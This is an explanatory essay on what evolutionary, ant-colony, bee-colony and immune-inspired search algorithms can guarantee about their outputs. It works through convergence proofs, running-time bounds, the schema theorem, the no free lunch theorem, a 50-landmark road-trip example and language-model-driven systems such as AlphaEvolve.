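# Evolutionary, Swarm and Immune-Inspired Search: What It Can and Cannot Guarantee About Its Outputs

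## Search by variation and selection, and the kinds of guarantee it could give

Evolutionary, swarm and immune-inspired algorithms search for good solutions to a problem by trying many candidates, scoring them, and using the scores to choose what to try next. They borrow loosely from natural selection, the foraging of ants and bees, and the vertebrate immune system. People apply them to scheduling, routing, engineering design and similar problems, usually where there are far too many possible solutions to check one by one. Because the methods depend on chance and work from scores alone, it is not obvious what they can guarantee about their outputs. Researchers have proved many results about this, but these concern several different kinds of guarantee, and a method can meet one kind without meeting others.

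### Searching with nothing but scores

A candidate is one possible solution that the search can score, such as a string of bits, a route or a computer program. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score, and the search gets no other information about the goal. (When lower scores are better, as with the length of a route, authors often call it a "cost function" or "objective function".) Scoring one candidate once is called an evaluation. Black-box search gets information about a problem only by submitting candidates and reading their scores. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, contrasts it with the white-box setting, where the algorithm has all the problem's data and can work on it directly.

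In Doerr's blueprint, a black-box algorithm draws a candidate at random from a probability distribution over all candidates, evaluates it, revises the distribution using the scores so far, and draws again. Blind random sampling is the case in which the distribution never changes. Evolutionary, swarm and immune-inspired algorithms change it by rules that make candidates resembling earlier successes more likely.

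An optimum is a candidate with the best possible score. A local optimum has the best score only among the candidates near it, and what counts as near depends on the changes the search can make. On a route, a common change is to remove two legs and reconnect the pieces the other way round. A search that accepts only changes that improve the route stops when no change of this kind does. Dorigo and Stützle (2019), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, warn that such searches easily end in a local optimum and that the result depends strongly on the starting route.

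Random mutation can let a search escape a local optimum. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) compares two searches on strings of n bits. One flips exactly one bit per step and stays at the first local optimum it reaches. The other flips each bit independently with probability 1/n. It changes one bit on average but can change any number, so every step has some chance of producing any candidate.

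On problems with smoothly varying numbers, a gradient would avoid much of this trial and error by showing how a small change in each number affects the score, and so which way to move. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*, survey problems that offer no gradient because the score comes from a simulation or other program that returns only a value. They also caution that people sometimes choose such methods for convenience, which usually means less accuracy, greater expense or a lower limit on problem size. Software can often generate derivatives from the simulation's code or estimate them from the differences between nearby scores. Routes and bit strings, however, have no gradient. Lehre and Oliveto add that people also use black-box search because they often lack the money, the time or the understanding of the problem to design a special algorithm.

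Evaluating candidates is generally the most demanding part of the search, so researchers measure effort by the number of evaluations rather than by time. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on an evolutionary method for numerical problems, says that any measure of performance must consider both the score reached and the number of evaluations used. It does not set the global optimum as the aim, since that is "often neither feasible nor relevant in practice". In some recent systems a language model writes the new candidates, and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that a run takes tens of thousands of model calls. It also reports that independent sampling, which queries the model repeatedly without feeding back earlier results, can often match the evolutionary loop with a fraction of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes),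 so selection does not always justify the extra computation.

### Four families

Genetic algorithms, which became popular in the 1970s, are a type of evolutionary algorithm modeled on natural selection. They keep a population of candidates, but much of the theory deals with simpler evolutionary algorithms, including one that keeps only a single candidate.

Ant colony optimisation imitates the chemical trails that ants use to mark paths to food. Dorigo and Stützle, both leading developers of the method, report that its first version, Ant System, handled route problems of up to 75 cities but could not compete with the best specialised programs. They say later versions achieved world-class results on problems such as scheduling and sequential ordering.

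Dervis Karaboga proposed the artificial bee colony algorithm in 2005, modeling it on foraging honey bees. In Erciyes University's *Artificial Bee Colony (ABC) Algorithm*, his research group compares candidate solutions to food sources and their fitness to the amount of nectar.

Artificial immune systems are a looser family. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) traces the founding approaches (clonal selection, negative selection and immune networks) to earlier theoretical models by immunologists. Not all of these approaches optimise. Forrest and colleagues first implemented negative selection in 1994, and according to *Artificial Dendritic Cells* (2009) it was mainly used in computer security, where the task is to detect departures from normal behaviour.

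### One route, six promises

*Computing the optimal road trip across the U.S.* (Olson, 2015) used a genetic algorithm to plan a driving loop through 50 American landmarks. Tracy Staedter had picked the stops, at least one in each of the 48 contiguous states, and the route had to stay within the country. This is a travelling salesman problem, like planning a delivery round with 50 addresses. Olson looked up 2,450 driving distances, one for each ordered pair of stops, and the algorithm produced a loop of 13,699 miles in less than a minute.

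William Cook, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then solved the same problem exactly. On Olson's distances, the shortest loop is 22,015,038 metres, about 36 kilometres shorter than Olson's 22,050,978. Cook also disputed the claim, repeated in the press, that no computer could find the best loop because there are too many to examine. He pointed out that 50 students can line up in as many orders as there are routes through 50 stops, yet they can sort themselves by height without trying them all. The genetic algorithm scored whole routes by their total length. Cook's method has the white-box advantage of working directly on the table of distances, and it takes a fraction of a second on a phone.

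With these two loops and one table, it is possible to separate six promises that people tend to run together.

The least demanding guarantee is that the best score never gets worse during the run. Elitism, the rule of always keeping the best candidate found so far, is enough to ensure this, and Lehre and Oliveto regard that condition as trivial to satisfy. This compares the program's results only with its own earlier ones, so a program that finds one bad route and never improves on it still meets the guarantee.

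Eventual convergence means that the probability of having found the optimum tends to one as the search runs without end. Repeatedly shuffling the 50 stops at random is enough to guarantee this. Olson counts about 3 × 10^64 orderings. Each loop appears 100 times among them, because it can start at any of 50 stops and run in either direction. If there is a single shortest loop, a random shuffle therefore finds it about once in 3 × 10^62 tries. At a billion shuffles a second, the average wait is around 10^46 years.

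That calculation gives an expected running time, the average number of evaluations until the search first finds the optimum. A guarantee based on it is useful only when the number is small. Theorists usually call a search efficient on a class of problems if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Averages can also mislead. If 99 runs out of 100 need 1,000 evaluations and the last needs ten million, the average is about 101,000, which is far from the length of any run. Lehre and Oliveto therefore recommend also looking at the probability of success within a given number of steps.

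Another kind of guarantee is an approximation ratio, which limits how many times worse than the optimum a returned solution can be. Cook calculated a ratio of 1.0016 for Olson's loop, which he could do because he knew the optimum. Olson called his result "near-perfect" and was right, but his method did not guarantee it.

A lower bound can sometimes guarantee a ratio even when the optimum is unknown. If no tour can be shorter than L, a tour of length U is at most U/L times as long as the best one. Cook's team describes how to get such a bound in University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The method relaxes the problem by allowing fractions of a traveller on each road, instead of requiring each road to be either taken or not, provided that the fractions arriving at every city sum to one and so do the fractions leaving it. Every real tour is also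 a solution of the relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum cannot exceed the true one. The method then adds restrictions step by step to tighten the bound. When Cook wrote about Olson's trip, this method had shown that a tour of 115,475 American towns and cities was at most 1.000096 times as long as the optimum, though nobody had proved it optimal.

The fifth promise is that the result has some stated property, whatever its score. Staedter and Olson wanted a trip that stayed within the United States. The direct drive between Vermont and Michigan crosses Canada, and minimising distance does not rule that out, so Olson added a stop at Cleveland to force the route south of the border. Anyone can check the property by following the route on a map. A very inefficient loop may have this property even when the shortest loop lacks it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues,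 2026) applies the idea to spacecraft controllers, where a separate checker must confirm a proof of the stated property before a run can return the design.

The last kind of guarantee is that the result will behave as intended in use. Olson's loop failed to do so in Delaware. Cook explains on a companion page at the University of Waterloo that a Google Maps query for the New Castle Historic District had returned a spot in the middle of the state, so the published route did not come within an hour's drive of the real place. Cook's proven optimum used the same table and had the same error. He had offered $10,000 to anyone who could shorten it by a metre, but the error did not put that money at risk, because the offer concerned only route lengths calculated from the table. Adding a detour to New Castle and back would have lengthened the trip by two hours, and the better repair changed the order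 of the stops around Philadelphia and Cape May.

A closed bridge would cause the same problem even if the data contained no mistakes. If every distance is correct on the day of the search and a flood destroys a bridge the next morning, the route is still provably the shortest on the map supplied, but the van has to turn round. A route can also work well in practice without a proof. Cook judged Olson's loop to be about as good as one a careful person could trace with a pencil, and a driver who first corrected the Delaware stop would hardly notice a difference of 36 kilometres in 22,000.

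So almost none of these guarantees implies another. The exception is that a search with a finite expected running time must also converge eventually. The guarantees also overlap somewhat, because "within one per cent of the optimum" is a property that someone could state and try to prove. But it is an unusual property because it depends on how the route compares with every route nobody has looked at, whereas whether the route stays inside the country depends on that route alone.

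### Guarantees on the process and guarantees on the output

Three of these guarantees describe the search: the best score never gets worse, the search eventually finds the optimum, and it does so within some expected time. They hold before anyone runs the search, and the last two are probabilistic, taken over all the random choices it might make. None of them is about the specific route that a particular run has printed.

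This matters because most such searches have no way to detect that they have reached an optimum. Lehre and Oliveto point out that they do not halt by themselves, and that in practice users fix the number of evaluations in advance. The expected running time is measured up to the point when the search first reaches an optimum, but nothing in the run shows when that happens. Cook gives an example on the 50 landmarks using the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, a hill-climbing method that starts from a random tour and repeatedly swaps sets of legs for better ones. The heuristic reaches the shortest possible loop and stops because it finds no further improvement, but it would stop the same way at a local optimum.

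A guarantee about the search process gives a probability that its output is optimal. If a theorem covers the problem and gives a 99 per cent chance of finding an optimum within a million evaluations, the result of one such run is optimal with 99 per cent probability. The better result of two independent runs has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of not being optimal. Without such a theorem, a long run that has stopped improving does not provide this probability.

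A guarantee on the output, by contrast, applies to one route, however that route was found. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson proved by hand calculation that their tour of 49 American cities was the shortest possible. Procter & Gamble ran a contest in 1962 for the best route through 33 cities, and mathematicians later proved that the winning entries were optimal, which the winners could not have known. A guarantee about the ratio can apply to an algorithm or to a single output. Some algorithms guarantee a fixed ratio on every problem they accept, and so for every result they return, while the bound on the 115,475-stop tour applies only to that tour.

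Large computations now use separate programs to find good solutions and to guarantee their quality. For the South Korean walking tour, which the team completed in March 2025, the program LKH searched for very good tours and Concorde supplied the guarantee. In 2026, Olson added a note to his post with a rebuilt landmark trip that he says is proven to be the fastest, unlike the one the genetic algorithm found.

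How an output behaves in use is also a property of the output, but no calculation on the supplied data can establish it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this for their spacecraft controllers, where people still have to review the choice of property and the model's assumptions. The University of Waterloo team also limits its claim about a walking tour of 81,998 bars to the walking times that routing software estimated. By those estimates, the tour takes 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days, and no other order of stops would be even one second shorter.

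## Genetic algorithms and reaching the optimum eventually

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces it with a new population bred from the better members. Someone must first choose an encoding, which is a way of writing each candidate as a string that the algorithm can cut and alter. For example, six yes-or-no decisions can be written as six bits. When the candidates are routes, joining the front half of one list of 50 landmarks to the back half of another usually produces a list that repeats some landmarks and misses others, so genetic algorithms for routes combine parents in special ways.

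### One generation by hand

Take four six-bit strings, each scored by its number of ones. The optimum is 111111, which scores 6.

| String | Score | Probability per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 110010 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 010110 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 111010 | 4 | 4/12 |
| 000101 | 2 | 2/12 |

In proportional selection, a string's chance of being drawn as a parent is its score divided by the population's total score, here 12. The algorithm makes four independent draws, so it can draw a high-scoring string several times and never draw a low-scoring one. Suppose it draws 111010, 010110, 110010 and then 111010 again.

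Crossover takes the parents in pairs, cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the tails. Cutting 111010 and 010110 after position three gives 111110, which scores 5, and 010010, which scores 2. The total number of ones is still seven, but one child now has five of them. The other pair, 110010 and 111010, differ only in their third bit, so every cut gives back the same two strings.

All four strings now end in 0. The only string that ended in 1 was 000101, and none of the four draws selected it, which happens with probability (5/6)^4, or 48 per cent. Crossover alone can no longer produce 111111. Premature convergence begins this way, when the population loses a bit value that the optimum needs.

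Mutation can bring the piece back. It flips each bit independently with a small probability, say 1/6. The chance that it turns 111110 into 111111 is then 1/6 × (5/6)^5, or about 7 per cent, while the chance that it lowers the string's score is 53 per cent.

Replacement then swaps the old population for the new strings. If mutation changes nothing this time, the average score rises from 3 to 3.5.

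None of these steps guarantees that the best string survives. The four draws all miss 111010 with probability (2/3)^4, about 20 per cent, and even when the algorithm draws it, crossover or mutation may change it. Elitism removes this risk. A simple version copies the best string unchanged into the next population. Lehre and Oliveto describe a stricter version that pools parents and offspring and keeps only the highest-scoring strings.

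### Rudolph's convergence result

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) proves that the algorithm described above, with proportional selection, crossover and bit-flip mutation, does not converge to the optimum without elitism. It also proves that a version that remembers the best solution found does converge.

He assumes that the strings have a fixed length and the population has a fixed size, so there are finitely many possible populations. For four strings of six bits there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million. He also assumes that every score is positive. Counting ones breaks this rule only for 000000, which scores zero, and selecting from four such strings would require dividing by zero. Adding one to every score fixes the problem but changes the selection probabilities in the example to 4/16, 4/16, 5/16 and 3/16.

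Because the settings stay the same throughout the run, the probabilities for the next population depend only on the current one. This makes the search a Markov chain, a kind of random process whose long-run behaviour mathematicians understand well.

The main premise concerns mutation. If each of the l bits flips with probability p, and two strings differ in H places, then mutation turns one into the other with probability

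p^H × (1 − p)^(l − H).

The probability that mutation turns one population into any other may be tiny, but it is never zero as long as the mutation probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Proportional selection also has some chance of leaving the mutated population unchanged, so any population can follow any other in a single generation. A finite Markov chain with this property reaches every state in a finite average time, including the populations that contain an optimum. The search therefore eventually visits the optimum with probability one.

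The argument holds for any starting population and any crossover operator, so the result is very general, but the proof gives no reason to think crossover helps.

The same premise, that any population can follow any other, explains why the search does not keep an optimum once it finds one. Rudolph counts a genetic algorithm as converging if the probability that its current population contains an optimum tends to one. But populations without an optimum also have a positive probability in the long run, so the probability of holding one settles below one hundred percent. In each generation, the chance of losing the optimum is at least some fixed e > 0. The chance of keeping it for k generations in a row is therefore at most (1 − e)^k, which tends to zero as k grows, so the search finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

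Rudolph also warns against judging convergence by the average number of optimal strings in the population. That average can be 1.5 even if the population has three optimal strings half the time and none the other half. According to earlier work he cites, varying only the mutation rate over time does not help the algorithm converge either.

Adding a memory does help. Rudolph adds an extra slot to the population, which crossover, mutation and selection never change. Whenever the population contains a string better than the one in the slot, the algorithm copies it there. Once the slot holds an optimum, nothing can displace it. Since the search finds an optimum with probability one, the probability that the slot holds one tends to one. Rudolph credits the convergence to "the algorithmic trick of keeping track of the best solution found over time".

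His two convergence proofs cover the case where the best string is stored but takes no part in breeding. They do not cover the form of elitism in which that string also becomes a parent, because that changes the transition probabilities. For that case he cites earlier proofs, which also use Markov chains and reach the same conclusion.

### Random guessing converges too

Eventual convergence is as weak a guarantee here as it was for randomly shuffled landmarks. The argument for the memory slot also applies to a program that guesses strings at random and remembers the best one, because the program can guess any string after any other and never discards an optimum once it has stored it.

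If exactly one 100-bit string is optimal, random guessing takes an average of 2^100 guesses to find it, or about 10^30. At a billion evaluations a second, that takes about 40 trillion years. Going through the strings in order is better, because it is certain to finish after 2^100 evaluations. Rudolph regards convergence as a minimum requirement, but says that knowing about it is of no practical interest, since anyone can enumerate a finite set in finite time.

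A genetic algorithm does no better when the scores provide no guidance. Lehre and Oliveto discuss the "needle in a haystack" problem, in which one string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Until the search finds the needle, every string it tries scores 0, so selection has no basis for favoring one over another.

Scores can also make a search slower than blind guessing. Suppose that a string's score is its number of zeros, except that the string of all ones has the highest score of all. Selection then drives the search towards all zeros, and from there mutation has to flip every bit at once to reach the optimum. With a mutation rate of 1/n on n bits, this has probability 1/n^n. Lehre and Oliveto note that a simple elitist algorithm needs about n^n steps on some trap problems of this sort. For 100 bits that is around 10^200 steps, against 10^30 for blind guessing. The convergence theorem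 covers both, so we need the expected running time to tell a good search from a hopeless one.

### The schema theorem

For many years the best-known theory of genetic algorithms was the schema theorem, which John Holland introduced and David Goldberg popularised. A schema is a pattern that fixes some positions and leaves the others open. Writing x for an open position, 11xxxx matches every six-bit string that begins with two ones. The theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings in the next generation will match a schema, on average:

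(number matching now) × (their average score ÷ the population's average score) × (1 − c) × (1 − m)

Here c and m are upper limits on the probability that crossover and mutation, respectively, turn a matching string into one that does not match.

In the example, 110010 and 111010 match 11xxxx. Their average score is 3.5 and the population's is 3, so selection alone should produce 2 × 3.5/3, or 2.33, matching parents. Only one of the five places to cut a six-bit string separates the first two bits, so c is 1/5 if the algorithm always applies crossover. At a mutation rate of 1/6, both bits survive with probability 25/36. The bound is then 1.3, which is less than the two matching strings already in the population. It rises towards 2.33 as the crossover and mutation rates fall.

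The schema theorem shows that when crossover and mutation are mild, patterns whose current examples score above average tend to spread. But it covers only one generation at a time and depends on the strings in the current population. The schema xxxxx1 has one match, 000101, which scores 2. Selection should draw that string only 0.67 times on average, so the pattern is likely to become rarer, even though 111111 contains it. If no string in the population matches a schema, the theorem's bound is zero, and it gives no information about when the search might find a match.

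Rudolph shows that the theorem is not evidence that genetic algorithms find the optimum, although some accounts took it that way. It applies to the canonical algorithm, which does not converge. If every string in a population of n is already optimal, the theorem's lower bound on the number of optimal strings in the next generation is n × (1 − c) × (1 − m), which is less than n. The actual number may be higher, so the bound does not imply failure either. Lehre and Oliveto place the theorem among early theories that gave insight into how these algorithms behave rather than estimates of how well they perform. Rudolph adds that Holland mainly wanted a way to divide trials among uncertain options, whose rewards might change over time, while losing as little as possible along the way, rather than a way to find the optimum of a fixed problem.

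### When a language model writes the mutations

Genetic programming applies the same loop to computer programs. Classical mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with randomly generated code. In the newer form, a large language model takes the program as input and generates the change.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It had become generally available to Google Cloud customers by July 2026, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). As described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and provides a fitness function. This is usually a Python function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers better. AlphaEvolve cannot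 modify the fitness function (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. It samples a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the user's background material and instructions for making changes.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and the code that should replace it.
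4. The system applies the edits and runs the fitness function on the resulting program.
5. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. The model is shown several earlier programs at once and can combine ideas from them, which is the nearest thing to crossover. To save computing time, users can set a series of increasingly hard tests, and a program that does badly on an early test never reaches the later ones. A single evaluation can still take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

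The database handles selection and replacement. Novikov and colleagues say only that its method draws on MAP-Elites and island models, two existing ways of preserving variety. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into compartments by features such as program length and keeps the best in each, so a long program does not have to compete with a short one. Island models keep several populations apart and let them exchange candidates occasionally.

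Evolved programs often search for the answer rather than being the answer themselves. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects.

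Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in a similar way to look for faster methods of multiplying matrices. The system made 15 successive mutations to a standard optimisation program, and the resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices, which is what makes Strassen's method useful. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

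These results are strong, but they show only what particular runs found. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and list several where it failed to reach a result mathematicians already knew. They say it works best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps, and sometimes does poorly when it is not.

### Which parts of the proof survive

Anyone running AlphaEvolve can still save the program with the best score so far, even if the database deletes it. In the pipeline that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, the database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and removes some when it is full. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) covers a related search at Amazon, in which a language model rewrites prompts instead of programs. It proves that if the search stores each candidate's score and always keeps the highest-scoring candidate, the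 best stored score cannot fall, however bad the model's suggestions are.

However, a stored score can be wrong if the fitness function tests candidates on a random sample of cases. Some candidates will score well by luck, and a search that always keeps the highest score will tend to keep them. Retesting every candidate at each step avoids relying on earlier lucky scores, but it can cause the search to discard the best candidate. With four candidates and three edits to each, Acharya and colleagues calculate that the search needs at least 145 fresh cases per candidate to keep the risk of a loss as large as 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, below 5 per cent per step. This problem does not arise in Rudolph's proof because each string has one fixed score.

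His assumption of finitely many strings also fails because programs can grow, though limiting their length would restore it. Alternatively, Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which elitist algorithms converge in any kind of space. Variable length is therefore not the main obstacle, but someone would still have to show that the language model meets these conditions.

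The Markov chain model is harder to apply to AlphaEvolve. Each step depends on the whole database, which grows during the run, and users can also let the model rewrite the instructions in its own prompts. One could treat the database and prompts together as the state of the process, but the set of states would then not be fixed and finite, so Rudolph's theorems about finite chains would not apply.

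The most serious gap for mutation by a language model is the premise that mutation can turn any candidate into any other. A one-line formula shows this for bit flips, but there is no such formula for a language model. The model generates text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. If every token always had a nonzero probability, every program up to the length limit would too. But many systems exclude unlikely tokens, which may make some programs unreachable. Even without such a cut-off, the probability of a particular unusual program could be so small that the guarantee would be no better than the one for random guessing.

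Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how varied a language model's mutations are. They had the model mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so that selection played no part. They did 150 such runs, using 50 differently worded instructions. In 87 per cent of the runs, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures, and most of the variation was small substitutions, such as "left" for "right". Classical random mutation produced about 143 structures per run from the same starting programs.

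The prompt's wording had a large and unpredictable effect. The model averaged 140 structures per run when prompted for "exploratory modifications" but only 1.7 when prompted for "a small mutation". Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as six distinct programs in 300 steps and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing as many as 301, counting the starting program.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that a language model's mutations spread through the space of programs as random ones do. It does not prove that any program is unreachable, because a run of 300 steps cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one. The result also may not carry over to AlphaEvolve. The experiment used a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, while AlphaEvolve has selection and a database designed to preserve variety, both of which may lead the model to write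 programs it otherwise rarely would.

*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) analyses the long-run behaviour of such searches by assuming, without proving it, that mutation is reversible, meaning roughly that in the long run each change occurs as often as its opposite. Bit flips satisfy this because a flip and its reverse are equally likely. It is not known whether a language model's changes are also reversible.

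Acharya and colleagues assume instead that, from any candidate that falls short of the best by more than a chosen margin, the model has at least some fixed probability of proposing an improvement. If that probability were 5 per cent, a step that made three edits to each of four candidates, or twelve edits in all, would produce at least one improvement 46 per cent of the time. A slightly stronger assumption gives a bound on the number of steps. They say they cannot prove the assumption, and they measure a proxy for it. If the assumption fails, the search stops improving but does not get worse.

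The choice of model may therefore matter, whereas Rudolph's theorem holds for any mutation rate between 0 and 1. Georgiev and colleagues found that using a cheap model was the most economical way to beat the published bound on one fairly simple problem. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions.

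## How long the search takes, and why no method is best on every problem

Knowing that a search eventually converges doesn't tell us how long it will take, so theorists also derive the expected running time, which is the average number of evaluations needed to reach an optimum. Each result covers one algorithm on one kind of problem and is usually a formula in n, the length of the string.

### One bound in full

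The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy independently with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Theorists call it the (1+1) EA, for one parent and one offspring. In the problem known as OneMax, it has to maximise the number of ones in the string.

If i of the n bits are still zeros, the score rises whenever one of those zeros flips and no other bit does. For any particular zero, this has probability 1/n × (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). The second factor is never less than 1/e, or about 0.37, so the i zeros together give a probability of at least i/(en). An event with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average, so the next improvement takes at most en/i evaluations on average.

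Because the algorithm never accepts a lower score, it has to wait at most once for each number of zeros. At worst it starts with n zeros and removes them one at a time, so the total is at most

e × n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

For n = 100, the sum in brackets is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations. Lehre and Oliveto call this technique artificial fitness levels. The analyst sorts the candidates into levels by score, finds a minimum probability of moving up from each level, and adds up the waits. Lehre and Oliveto also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate, n log n, so a better analysis could improve only the constant factor.

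The bound allows 614 evaluations to get from 100 zeros to ten, and another 796 to remove those ten, so someone who would accept 90 correct bits can stop in less than half the time. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Doerr and Neumann, 2020) describes fixed-target analysis, which studies how long a search takes to reach a given quality, and related work on how good the result will be after a fixed number of evaluations.

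The average also gives a guarantee for a single run. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative reaches twice its average at most half the time, so the search has at most a 1/2 chance of not finishing within about 2,820 evaluations. The bound of 1,410 holds from any starting string, so the same limit applies to each further stretch of 2,820 evaluations. After seven stretches, or just under 20,000 evaluations, the probability that the search has not found the optimum is below 1 per cent.

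### Gaps and traps

This proof works because a single flip can always improve the score. If the score instead rises with the number of ones up to 97, drops at 98 and 99, and is highest at 100, the search soon reaches a string with three zeros. It must then flip those three bits in one step and leave the other 97 alone, which has probability (1/100)^3 × 0.99^97 and takes 2.65 million evaluations on average. Theorists call this function Jump and write k for the width of the gap. Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by about 100, so a gap of five takes about 26 billion evaluations.

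A gap takes fewer evaluations to cross if there are many ways across. If ten zeros remain and flipping any three of them is enough, 120 combinations work, and the wait is at most about 22,000 evaluations.

On the trap function described earlier, the search has to flip every bit at once to reach the optimum. Lehre and Oliveto point out that no problem can be worse for the (1+1) EA, because from any string it has at least a 1/n^n chance of reaching the optimum in one step.

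| Problem on 100 bits | Hardest step | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones (OneMax) | flip the one bit still wrong | at most 1,410 |
| Number of ones before the first zero (LeadingOnes) | flip one particular bit, at every level | at most 27,200 |
| Gap of three | flip three particular bits together | about 2.65 million |
| Trap | flip all 100 bits together | about 10^200 |

How long the search takes depends on how many improvements it needs and how likely each one is. The size of the search space does not explain the difference between the four problems, since they all have 2^100 candidates and one optimum.

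The same holds for a more practical problem, vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every link has a chosen point at one or both ends. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes a class of networks on which, with a suitable fitness function, any selection that is not already optimal can be improved by a single flip. On networks in general, however, earlier work that Lehre cites shows that the (1+1) EA can need exponential time to find even a poor solution. A simple greedy method quickly finds a cover at most twice the minimum size on any network, so a problem can be hard for an evolutionary algorithm even when another method handles it well.

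### When a population or crossover helps

Practical genetic algorithms keep many strings. The standard model of this, the (μ+1) EA, keeps μ strings. In each step it adds a mutated copy of one chosen at random, then discards the worst. The extra strings don't speed up the search on OneMax, where Carsten Witt proved that the running time is μn + n log n, up to constant factors.

On other problems, population size can greatly affect the search time, in either direction. Belder, Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ+1) EA on BinVal*, cite functions on which increasing the population by a constant factor cuts the time from exponential to polynomial. They also cite functions on which turning a zero into a one always raises the score, yet a larger population slows the search by more than any polynomial factor.

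Their own result concerns BinVal, which reads the string as a binary number. The first bit is worth more than all the others together, so a string can gain one important bit, lose many minor ones and still score higher. The abstracts in SIGEVO's *FOGA '25* (2025), the proceedings of a theory conference, include a bound for this problem that grows with the fifth power of the population size μ. Belder and colleagues reduced it to order μ log μ × n log n. Again leaving out constants, this lowers the factor due to the population from 100,000 to about 23 for a population of ten.

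The improvement comes from tracking how a useful new bit spreads through the population by copying. Another mutation can disrupt the spread before every string has the bit. The earlier proof used one worst-case probability of disruption throughout, whereas Belder and colleagues show that disruption becomes less likely as fewer wrong bits remain. Their bound is now within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

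Crossover can help a great deal with gaps. Suppose two 100-bit strings have three zeros each, all in different places. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, and the parents differ in six places, so the child is all ones with probability 1/64. Mutation may then spoil it, so the optimum appears about once in 175 attempts, compared with once in 2.65 million by mutation alone. But this depends on the parents having zeros in different places, and strings descended from the same good ancestor often have them in the same places.

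Most of the theoretical work has therefore been about diversity. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, explain that the first proof that crossover helps on Jump assumed crossover was used far more rarely than it is in practice. With ordinary crossover rates and no special measures to preserve diversity, the best proven time is roughly n^(k − 1), a factor of n faster than mutation alone.

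Opris and Antipov get a much shorter expected time by often choosing the two most different strings as parents. Mutation occasionally produces a pair that is further apart than any before. Crossover then produces more pairs at the same distance, so the population is unlikely to lose that distance before mutation increases it again. With a large enough population, the expected time is of order k × 4^k × n log n. For n = 100 and a gap of five, this is about 2.4 million, compared with 10 billion for n^k, ignoring constant factors.

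However, Jump may make crossover look better than it is. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that a successful crossover on Jump ends the run, so it does not matter that crossover usually reduces diversity. In practice, crossover should help repeatedly during a run. The paper introduces an algorithm that preserves more diversity after each success, and proves that it takes time of order n^(5/3) × (log n)^(2/3) on LeadingOnes, where progress comes in many small steps. Standard genetic algorithms need order n^2.

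### The no free lunch theorem

Each of these results concerns one algorithm on one kind of problem. The no free lunch theorem gives a precise sense in which no method can be better than the others on all problems. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that, for a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, all search algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice have the same average performance over all functions that assign a score to each candidate, if every function counts equally.

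If there are three candidates and each can score 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible functions. Whichever candidate a search tries first scores 1 in four of them. In those four, each of the other two candidates scores 1 twice and 0 twice, so the first score gives no information about them. The same is true if the first score is 0, and at every later step in larger examples. Averaged over all functions, a search that looks near good candidates does no better than one that looks near bad ones.

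A sharper version of the theorem covers smaller sets of functions. The averages are equal for every pair of non-repeating algorithms if and only if the set is closed under permutation and all its functions are equally likely. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any member function's scores among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set.

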